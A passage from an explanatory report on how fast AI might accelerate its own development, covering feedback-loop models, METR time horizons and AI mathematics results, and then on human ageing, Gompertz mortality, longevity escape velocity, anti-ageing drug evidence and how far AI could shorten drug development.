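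The odds rise down the table because physical production is less subject to diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials. The delays also get longer, so the most likely kind of explosion is the slowest to start. In the scenario the three writers call "bumpy", software rapidly improves a thousandfold and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for new chips and factories. People would then live for years with AI somewhat better than they are, a possibility policymakers have given little thought.

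All these figures are rough guesses that exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The full-stack odds also depend on robots that can mine, transport and build without human help, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most of AI. Davidson and colleagues note that the type of explosion affects who gains power. One company with enough chips could carry out a software explosion alone, but a full-stack explosion would need the industrial capacity of many firms and countries.

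### How long each cycle takes

In the simple model with r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, about nine times the length of the first. If the first doubling took three months, software capability would become infinite in a little over two years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the popular use of the word to mean a future technological upheaval comes from models like this one. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, but it is uncertain whether the model describes any substantial part of the growth in software capability.

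Ord shows that the singularity depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains a better one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If no cycle can be shorter than, say, one week, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

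A singularity requires cycles to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If they last 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But the total has no limit if they last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, so there is no singularity however much each cycle achieves.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could keep shortening the cycles indefinitely. A program can rewrite the instructions around a model in seconds, but that accounts for only a little of what makes AI better, and training a new model takes months. He therefore expects progress to speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off as software nears its limits.

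This makes the most extreme predictions less plausible, but it does not make the process safe. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change. It is hard to know in advance which path AI is on. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is equally compatible with approaching a singularity and with never reaching one. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than intelligence.

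### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2025) that the growth these models assume is implausible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take an intelligence explosion seriously but list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest arguments against one. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he finds the best-known philosophical defences of it, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, inadequate.

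One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it does not show that r is below 1. An 18-fold rise is about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. Davidson and colleagues similarly estimate that each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If the researchers are computer programs, such progress can make it possible to run enough extra researchers to keep finding ideas, even as ideas become much harder to find.

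Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing has produced roughly linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. One reply, drawn from Ord's discussion of measurement, is that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also makes "orders of magnitude more intelligent" an unclear claim, because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

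His remaining points, about bottlenecks and physical limits, are harder to answer. The estimate that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude rests partly on a comparison with how efficiently the human brain learns, and its authors admit very wide uncertainty. Thorstad's argument is most persuasive against rapid growth to vastly superhuman AI, and much weaker against three years of progress in one year, which doesn't require unlimited ideas or energy.

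### Time horizons and the limits of measuring them

If AI is speeding up its own development, its abilities should improve at an increasing rate. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

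METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

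A feedback loop would produce faster doubling, but rising spending on chips could too. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, so it can no longer tell from its tests whether the best models are keeping to the trend.

The measure has a deeper problem that longer tasks would not fix. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a model's success rate on these tasks rose the last few percentage points to 100%, its horizon would become infinite, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at choosing which research question to pursue.

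### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has tried to measure the loop more directly. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs independent confirmation. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

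These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would still take 74% as long as before, making it only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude does help with the rest, so the speedup could be larger, but a company can hand over much of its research to AI without a proportional speedup in progress. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, greater AI participation alone does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

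Cunningham and colleagues tested that condition. They asked whether AI capabilities would now keep accelerating even if companies added no researchers or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort (about 1)
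- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index (unknown)
- the points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (about 6.5)

The productivity gain from each extra point therefore has to be above about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, Anthropic's best model scored about 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 does. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold.

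The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would reduce the estimate to about 4% a point. But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite another estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Their calculation is therefore only modest evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026.

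There are also signs that the loop is strengthening. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its models and its staff, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, and a company may use more computing on agents simply because they have become convenient. But even if the return has averaged 9% since early 2025, it could be much higher today.

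Forecasts differ partly because they concern different steps of the process. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Both he and the forecasters could be right, because a system that can build its successor may still need just as many chips and as much time.

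### AI results in mathematics

The clearest evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so that software can verify every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results, which have been checked to very different degrees.

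| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Faster ways to multiply matrices (2025) | Verified, since anyone can check the algebra directly |
| A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers | Proposed and formalised in Lean |
| 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
| A proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | OpenAI claims a proof; Genewein and colleagues do not describe it as formalised |
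| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how long certain logic problems take to solve | Candidates only |

Even excluding the unverified results, AI systems now produce large amounts of new mathematics, which would have seemed remarkable two years ago. Such work can also speed up AI development. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found the matrix methods that are the oldest result in the table, sped up one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was a small part of training.

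Mathematics may also give too favourable an impression of what AI can do in research generally. AI companies train their models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when software can check an answer immediately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI could start to progress faster in programming, mathematics and the optimisation of its own algorithms well before it does so in less orderly work. An explosion of that kind might produce a system far better at mathematics than any human, but the system would still have to wait months for the result of an experiment on mice. This is one reason biology may not speed up as mathematics has.

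## Ageing, mortality and what radical life extension would require

AI could lengthen lives in several ways. A cure for one common disease would add a few years to the average life. A drug that slowed ageing might add decades, and only an end to ageing would add many centuries. These gains differ so much because of how the risk of death changes with age.

### The Gompertz law

A person's mortality hazard is, roughly, the chance of dying within the next year. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that it rises exponentially over much of adult life, as Kirkwood (2015) recounts in *Deciphering death*. In symbols:

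hazard at age x = a·e^(bx)

Here a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how fast it climbs. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) gives values for US men in 2010–2019 of about 0.000058 for a and 0.085 for b. The hazard therefore doubles about every eight years (ln 2 / b). A man's chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.2% at 40, 1% at 60 and 5% at 80. The law doesn't hold for children, and it understates deaths among young men, who take more risks.

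Suppose a new medicine halved the risk of death at every adult age. Because that risk doubles every eight years, a man of 68 would then face the risk that a man of 60 faces today. His risk would go on doubling every eight years, so he would gain about eight years of life, far less than the doubling of life expectancy that many people expect.

The table applies the same arithmetic to larger changes, using the figures for US men.

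| Change from age 30 onwards | Average age at death | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – |
| Hazard halved at every age | 87.4 | 8 |
| Hazard cut by 90% at every age | 106 | 27 |
| Hazard cut by 99% at every age | 133 | 54 |
| Hazard climbs half as fast (b halved) | 113.5 | 34 |

Even if medicine prevented 99 of every 100 deaths at each age, people would still die at 133 on average. Curing a disease that caused a quarter of deaths at every age would add only a little over three years to life expectancy, because the people saved from it would soon die of something else.

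Halving b, as in the last row, leaves a 30-year-old's risk of death unchanged but makes the risk double every sixteen years instead of every eight. That adds more years than preventing nine deaths in ten, which is why researchers who want much longer lives concentrate on ageing rather than on particular diseases.

### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

If b fell to zero, the hazard would stop rising with age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could develop rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's risk at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which he puts at about 0.07% a year. With a constant hazard, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so it would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

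Individual lifespans would vary very widely around this average. About 7% of people would die in the first century, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and half would be dead after roughly 990 years. These figures also depend heavily on the starting risk. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation with Swiss data and finds a median of 1,992 years if risk stayed at its age-20 level, and more than 10,000 years if it stayed at the level of a Swiss eight-year-old.

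Bostrom calls his estimate conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is fair for external causes of death, but the calculation assumes that medicine has removed every part of ageing that raises the risk of death. Partial success would give a much lower estimate.

Efimov and colleagues modelled how long people would live if treatments cured all of ageing except somatic mutations. These are random changes to DNA that build up in body cells over a lifetime and are especially hard to reverse. In the model, mutations kill cells at a steady rate, and an organ fails once too few cells remain. The liver can replace lost cells and lasts for thousands of years. Most neurons and heart muscle cells cannot divide, so the brain and heart fail much sooner. The estimated median lifespan was between 146 and 194 years.

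The model relies on rough guesses about how often a mutation kills a cell, and it excludes treatments that would replace cells on a large scale, so its exact numbers deserve little confidence. But it does show how one unsolved part of ageing could reduce a lifespan of many centuries to less than 200 years. Bostrom uses the 1,400-year figure to calculate how much risk from AI would be worth accepting, so his result depends heavily on how completely ageing is cured.

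### Longevity escape velocity

People could live for centuries without ageing being cured all at once, if treatments improved quickly enough. Longevity escape velocity is the hypothetical point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The biologist Aubrey de Grey set out the idea as "actuarial escape velocity" in *Escape Velocity* (2004). The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman made a similar argument the same year in their book *Fantastic Voyage*, advising readers to stay healthy long enough to benefit from better treatments later.

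De Grey compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, while a strong enough one carries the wearer upwards. He reasoned that a first generation of therapies might lengthen healthy life by 30%, or about twenty years. Scientists could use those years to develop a second generation, and so on.

He also worked out how fast this requires medicine to improve. Each birthday raises a person's hazard by about 9% on the US figures, so medicine has to cut the hazard at every age by about 8% a year just to keep that person's hazard from rising. De Grey's own round number was 10%. The cuts have to build on each other, as the example of a man who is 60 today shows.

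| His age | Yearly risk with today's medicine | Total cut needed to keep his risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1.0% | 8% |
| 70 | 2.2% | 57% |
| 80 | 5.2% | 82% |
| 90 | 12% | 92% |

Better treatment of heart disease and cancer might provide the early cuts in his risk of death. By the time he is 90, doctors would have to have removed more than nine-tenths of the risk that a 90-year-old now faces, and they would have to keep reducing it as he aged further. It is hard to see how they could do this without repairing the underlying damage. De Grey accepts this and proposes repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage rather than slowing their accumulation.

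Remaining life expectancy depends heavily on the age at which someone reaches escape velocity. If a man's risk of death stopped rising at 60, he could expect to live about another 105 years. If it stopped rising at 80, he could expect only about 19, because his risk would stay at a much higher level. De Grey concluded that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. This follows from his assumption that the 10% annual fall continues indefinitely, and doesn't show that it will.

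In 2004 he thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and might take 100. He has since said there is an even chance of reaching escape velocity by about the second half of the 2030s. Kurzweil told the *Guardian* in 2024 that he expected it in the early 2030s.

In an early forecast, de Grey saw a high probability that, within ten years and with perhaps $100 million a year of funding, scientists would triple the remaining life of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan. That would make their whole lives about 67% longer. After more than twenty years, no drug has come close to this in careful mouse studies. The missed date does not refute the forecast outright, because the forecast depended on the funding.

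### Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries

Over the twentieth century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade. In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky predicted that gains would slow and that average life expectancy was unlikely to pass 85. He and colleagues tested this in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024). In the paper, "radical life extension" means a continued gain of about three years per decade, far less than the centuries that Kurzweil and de Grey have in mind.

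Researchers compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Improvement slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that the longest-lived populations gained only six and a half years on average after 1990. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States.

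These are period figures, which combine the death rates at every age in a single year. No one lives a whole life under one year's rates. Cohort life expectancy instead covers people born in the same year, but demographers have to forecast the deaths that have not happened yet.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each successive birth year between 1900 and 1938. For the later cohorts, the forecast gains were 0.22 to 0.29 years, depending on the method. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no cohort born up to 2000 reaches that average.

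Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some of the methods underestimated those lifespans. For the leading countries, the errors were between 13% and 79% as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. Bias of this size could explain much of the slowdown under the worst method, but it could not explain all of the slowdown under any of them.

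The more persuasive evidence concerns children. In Switzerland, mortality before the age of five accounts for 54% of the slowdown, and mortality before twenty for 70%. The cohorts have already passed those ages, so these figures don't depend on forecasts. Child deaths fell so far in the early twentieth century that few remain to prevent. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast rate of improvement at every age, the average gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier pace.

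### Replies to the pessimists

In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024), Jdanov and Jasilionis, demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, agreed that further progress would be difficult. They argued that forecasters should also look at the longest-lived groups within countries, since others may later catch up with them.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracks life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe with about 400 million inhabitants. Among men in the worst-off tenth of regions, yearly gains in life expectancy fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 days in the 2010s. In the best-off tenth, they fell from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. Much of the overall slowdown was associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many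 of which better prevention and treatment could presumably postpone.

This is good evidence that rich countries have not yet reached a ceiling, but it offers little support for escape velocity, which would require a gain of at least 365 days a year. The 77 days men gained in the leading regions correspond to hazards falling by about 1.8% a year, less than a quarter of the necessary rate.

In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the non-profit lifespan.io, the life-extension advocate de Grey accepts the data in Olshansky's paper but says the paper gives no basis for calling breakthroughs against ageing "implausible". The biologist Steven Austad also finds the data compelling. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150, and he says the paper doesn't affect the bet because both men always assumed that winning it would take a breakthrough.

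The researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Olshansky himself describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing. The demographic studies describe what happens when medicine keeps treating one disease after another. They cannot estimate the chance of a new kind of treatment, because past death rates don't reflect one.

### Is there a maximum lifespan?

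The longest documented human life lasted 122 years. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* (2023) notes that the record has stood since 1997, which some researchers see as a sign of a fixed limit. *Limits to lifespan growth* (2023) puts such a limit near 125 years by fitting a curve to survival data for Swedish and Japanese women and extending it to the age at which the curve stops making sense. This estimate may reflect the choice of curve more than human biology, because so few people live long enough to test it.

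The Gompertz law contains no maximum age. It makes extreme ages very unlikely, but Flietner and colleagues point out that the record age should keep rising slowly as more people live and die. Some data suggest that the yearly risk of death stops climbing among the very old. If it levelled off at around 50%, about one in a thousand people aged 110 would reach 120, and no age would be impossible. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* disputes this levelling-off, since a few people with wrongly recorded ages can make the death rate in the oldest group look lower than it is.

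Whether medicine has so far slowed ageing itself is more relevant to AI. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) examines life tables for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. Death rates differ greatly between populations at younger ages but converge among the very old. In industrialised countries they converge between ages 95 and 100, as they did more than thirty years earlier, although far fewer people now die young. This fits the view that medicine has helped more people reach old age without much changing what happens to them once they are old.

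Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, draws a hopeful conclusion from much the same facts. Animals live past their usual maximum when scientists slow their ageing, and nobody has yet done this in people. A limit seen in untreated humans would then be weak evidence of a limit in treated ones.

### What has lengthened life in animals

The best evidence that drugs can slow ageing comes from the Interventions Testing Program, a US project that tests candidate drugs in genetically varied mice at three separate laboratories and publishes every result, including failures. By contrast, many other reports of longer-lived mice come from small studies that nobody has repeated.

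*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reviews the results up to this year. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life. The best single drug is rapamycin, which doctors already use to suppress the immune system after transplants. It raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Rapamycin combined with the diabetes drug acarbose raised it by 29% in males, the largest gain from any drug treatment in the programme.

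Rapamycin extends the lives of mice almost as much when they start taking it in middle age as when they start younger, which is encouraging for people already in middle age. It also seems to do more than prevent cancer, which kills about 80% of these mice. Treated mice had fewer age-related changes in the heart, liver, tendons and other tissues.

Other results are reasons for caution. Nine of the fourteen treatments worked only in males. Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females who started it late. Experts who propose drugs for the programme are right less than 20% of the time.

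It is very uncertain how much of this would carry over to people. A 25% gain on a human life of 80 years would be 20 years, which on the Gompertz figures is equivalent to cutting the hazard at every age by about 82%. But de Grey argued that long-lived species respond less to a restricted diet, which many of these drugs imitate. He expected them to gain little more time than short-lived species do, and a 25% gain for a mouse is only about seven months.

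Restricted diets extended the lives of rhesus macaques in one long study but not in another. The comparison animals were heavier in the first study, so part of the benefit may have come from avoiding overeating.

Treatments for ageing can be tested more quickly in pet dogs than in people, because dogs age several times faster, and they also share human homes. The Dog Aging Project, a US research programme, designed a trial, TRIAD, to compare the lifespans of several hundred dogs given either rapamycin or a placebo. The company Loyal is developing LOY-002, a daily pill for older dogs. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that the pill had a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness", one of the requirements for conditional approval. The agency was judging preliminary evidence, and its decision did not mean that treated dogs had lived longer.

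### Biomarkers and trials in people

No drug is known to slow ageing in humans, according to Austad and colleagues. Researchers would have to follow many people for many years to show directly that a drug lengthens life, so most trials measure a biomarker instead. One popular biomarker is the epigenetic clock, which estimates a person's "biological age" from chemical marks on their DNA.

Claims based on such clocks are easy to misread. The website FoundMyFitness, on its page *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, links to a report that sixteen weeks of vitamin D "reversed epigenetic aging by 1.85 years" in one group of adults. This does not show that they will live 1.85 years longer, because the treatment may have changed the marks that the clock measures without changing whatever eventually kills people.

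Austad and colleagues compare these clocks to a car's odometer, because they show how much someone has already aged. They would prefer a measure of how fast someone is ageing now, like a speedometer, and propose twelve candidates that differ between normal and slow-ageing mice. If the measures prove reliable, tests of new drugs in mice could be about four times faster and cost a twentieth as much. So far, most of the evidence comes from one group of laboratories using one stock of mice, and only two of the published measures work on blood samples.

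Human trials of rapamycin and related drugs show how a promising marker can mislead. In 2014 Joan Mannick and colleagues reported that everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved older volunteers' response to a flu vaccine. Five years later, in a larger trial, another drug acting on the same pathway failed to reduce respiratory illness in older people. In PEARL, a trial of rapamycin itself published in 2025, the drug had not significantly reduced deep abdominal fat, the main outcome, after 48 weeks. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain, but the trial had little more than a hundred participants and could not have detected an effect on lifespan.

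Some existing drugs reduce deaths. FoundMyFitness reports that the weight-loss drug semaglutide lowered mortality from all causes in a trial of overweight or obese people with heart disease, which lasted about three years. This is much stronger evidence than a change in a biomarker, though it only covers people who already had heart disease. Even if a drug cut everyone's risk of death by a fifth at every adult age, the Gompertz law implies that it would add less than three years of life.

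Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. Scientists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on a few genes. In partial reprogramming they stop early, hoping the cell will regain youthful functions but remain, say, a nerve cell. If the process goes too far, the cell may lose its identity or grow into a tumour.

The method has extended the lives of old animals, a result that *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) cites in favour of trying to extend human life. In a 2024 experiment by Macip and colleagues, very old mice given reprogramming genes lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. Their remaining life more than doubled, but their total lifespan rose by only about 7%. In January 2026 the US company Life Biosciences said that regulators had cleared it to begin a first human trial, in people with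 damaged optic nerves. Restoring their sight would be a major medical advance, but it would not rejuvenate other organs such as the heart and brain.

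## What AI can and cannot speed up in medical research

No treatment yet greatly lengthens human life, so the hope of living for centuries depends on how quickly scientists could develop one. Two leaders of AI companies have predicted extraordinary medical progress within about a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to do almost all the work that biologists now do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and founded the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, expects computer simulation to replace much laboratory work. Both have a commercial interest in being believed, but their arguments are specific enough to check.

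### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei considers what would follow from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and direct experiments in real laboratories. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years they would advance biology and medicine as far as people alone would have in 50 to 100. The results he lists include eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan to 150.

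The prediction depends on Amodei's view that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

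Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Cleverer scientists might have avoided the 25-year wait before the 2012 result, but it is much less clear how far they could have shortened the eleven years after it. Amodei accepts that experiments take time and often have to follow one another, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

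Amodei's case for doubling the lifespan is weaker. He calls a further doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, a gain that rich countries cannot repeat. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different biological problem but says he is willing to trust the trend anyway. On the Gompertz figures for US men, raising the average age at death to 150 would require cutting the risk of death at every age from 30 onwards by about 99.8%.

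Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei repeated the prediction at Davos in January 2025. He reasoned that if scientists would need 100 years to double the lifespan without AI, they might need only 5 to 10 with it. Someone could accept the tenfold acceleration and still doubt that scientists would double the lifespan in a century without AI.

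### Hassabis and simulated biology

Hassabis said in a television interview in April 2025 that there was "a good chance" of curing or preventing many diseases, perhaps within a decade, according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. His main evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million of them, and it won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing its shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits.

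Isomorphic Labs aims to predict the rest of what chemists need to know, such as whether a molecule will be toxic. Hassabis believes that moving this work from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient", Fortune (2026) reports. He expects the complete design system to take five to ten years, and according to Hvylya he considers clinical trials and regulation the harder problem. Even a perfectly designed molecule can fail in trials if its target turns out to have little to do with the disease.

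In August 2026 Hassabis announced that he would spend more time on Isomorphic. The blog post *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes him as writing that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world". In November the company raised $5 billion, the largest raise in biotechnology's history, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. It had not yet tested a drug in people, although in February it had hoped to begin by the end of the year.

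Aliza Apple, who runs an AI programme at the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks claims about curing all disease overstate what AI can do. "It would be great for them to cure one," she said in CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* (2026).

### From a target to a treatment

Drug development usually begins with a target, typically a protein whose activity seems to cause or worsen a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases. The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The discovery time comes from an industry survey cited in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and the times for animal tests and review are rough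 estimates.

| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share of drugs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a molecule that acts on the target | 2.5–4 years | – |
| Animal tests | Look for toxic effects before human use | 1 year or more | – |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Look for benefit in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
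| Phase 3 | Confirm benefit and safety in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
| Review | Regulator decides on approval | 6–12 months | – |

Including the gaps between stages, the whole process takes 10 to 15 years, according to industry figures that CNA quotes. Multiplying the three pass rates gives a success rate of about 6% for drugs that enter trials, though other estimates are nearer 10%. After approval, someone still has to manufacture the drug and pay for it, but Amodei points out that medicine has a good record of putting new inventions to use.

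AI already saves time in drug discovery. Novartis told CNA that the average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, which would reduce the total from about 64 weeks to 12.

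Companies also report some savings at later stages of development. Sanofi says it gained at least a year on an asthma drug because an AI-based analysis let it skip a study comparing doses. Anthropic claims that Novo Nordisk cut the writing of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). These figures are plausible, but they all come from companies describing their own success, and they mostly concern design and paperwork rather than the time spent observing patients. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, suggested in January that AI might eventually take five years off discovery but could not bypass safety trials in people (Fortune, 2026).

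### What happens if discovery becomes ten times faster

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, one to test in animals, six to test in humans and one to review. The total is twelve years, near the middle of the usual range.

| Scenario | Discovery | Tests, trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
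| Discovery takes no time at all | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Only tests, trials and review become twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Discovery ten times faster and the rest twice as fast | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |

Making discovery ten times faster shortens the total time by only 30%. Making it instantaneous would save less than five months more. Halving the time for everything after discovery would shorten the total time as much as instantaneous discovery would, without requiring any improvement in AI.

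The table shows how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all at once, patients would wait 8.4 years for the first and then receive ten times as many. Amodei relies on this kind of parallel work. Testing that many candidates would require ten times as many trial volunteers and hospitals, unless fewer candidates failed. A higher success rate could therefore matter more than speed. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments.

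Parallel work helps less when one treatment has to build on the results of another, as in longevity escape velocity. If each generation of therapies had to wait for the previous generation's trials, three generations would take about 25 years in the example, compared with 36 at the present pace.

### Why trials of ageing drugs are especially slow

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well, and by his count regulators approved them in nine months. Whether a treatment for ageing could be approved as quickly depends on what it does.

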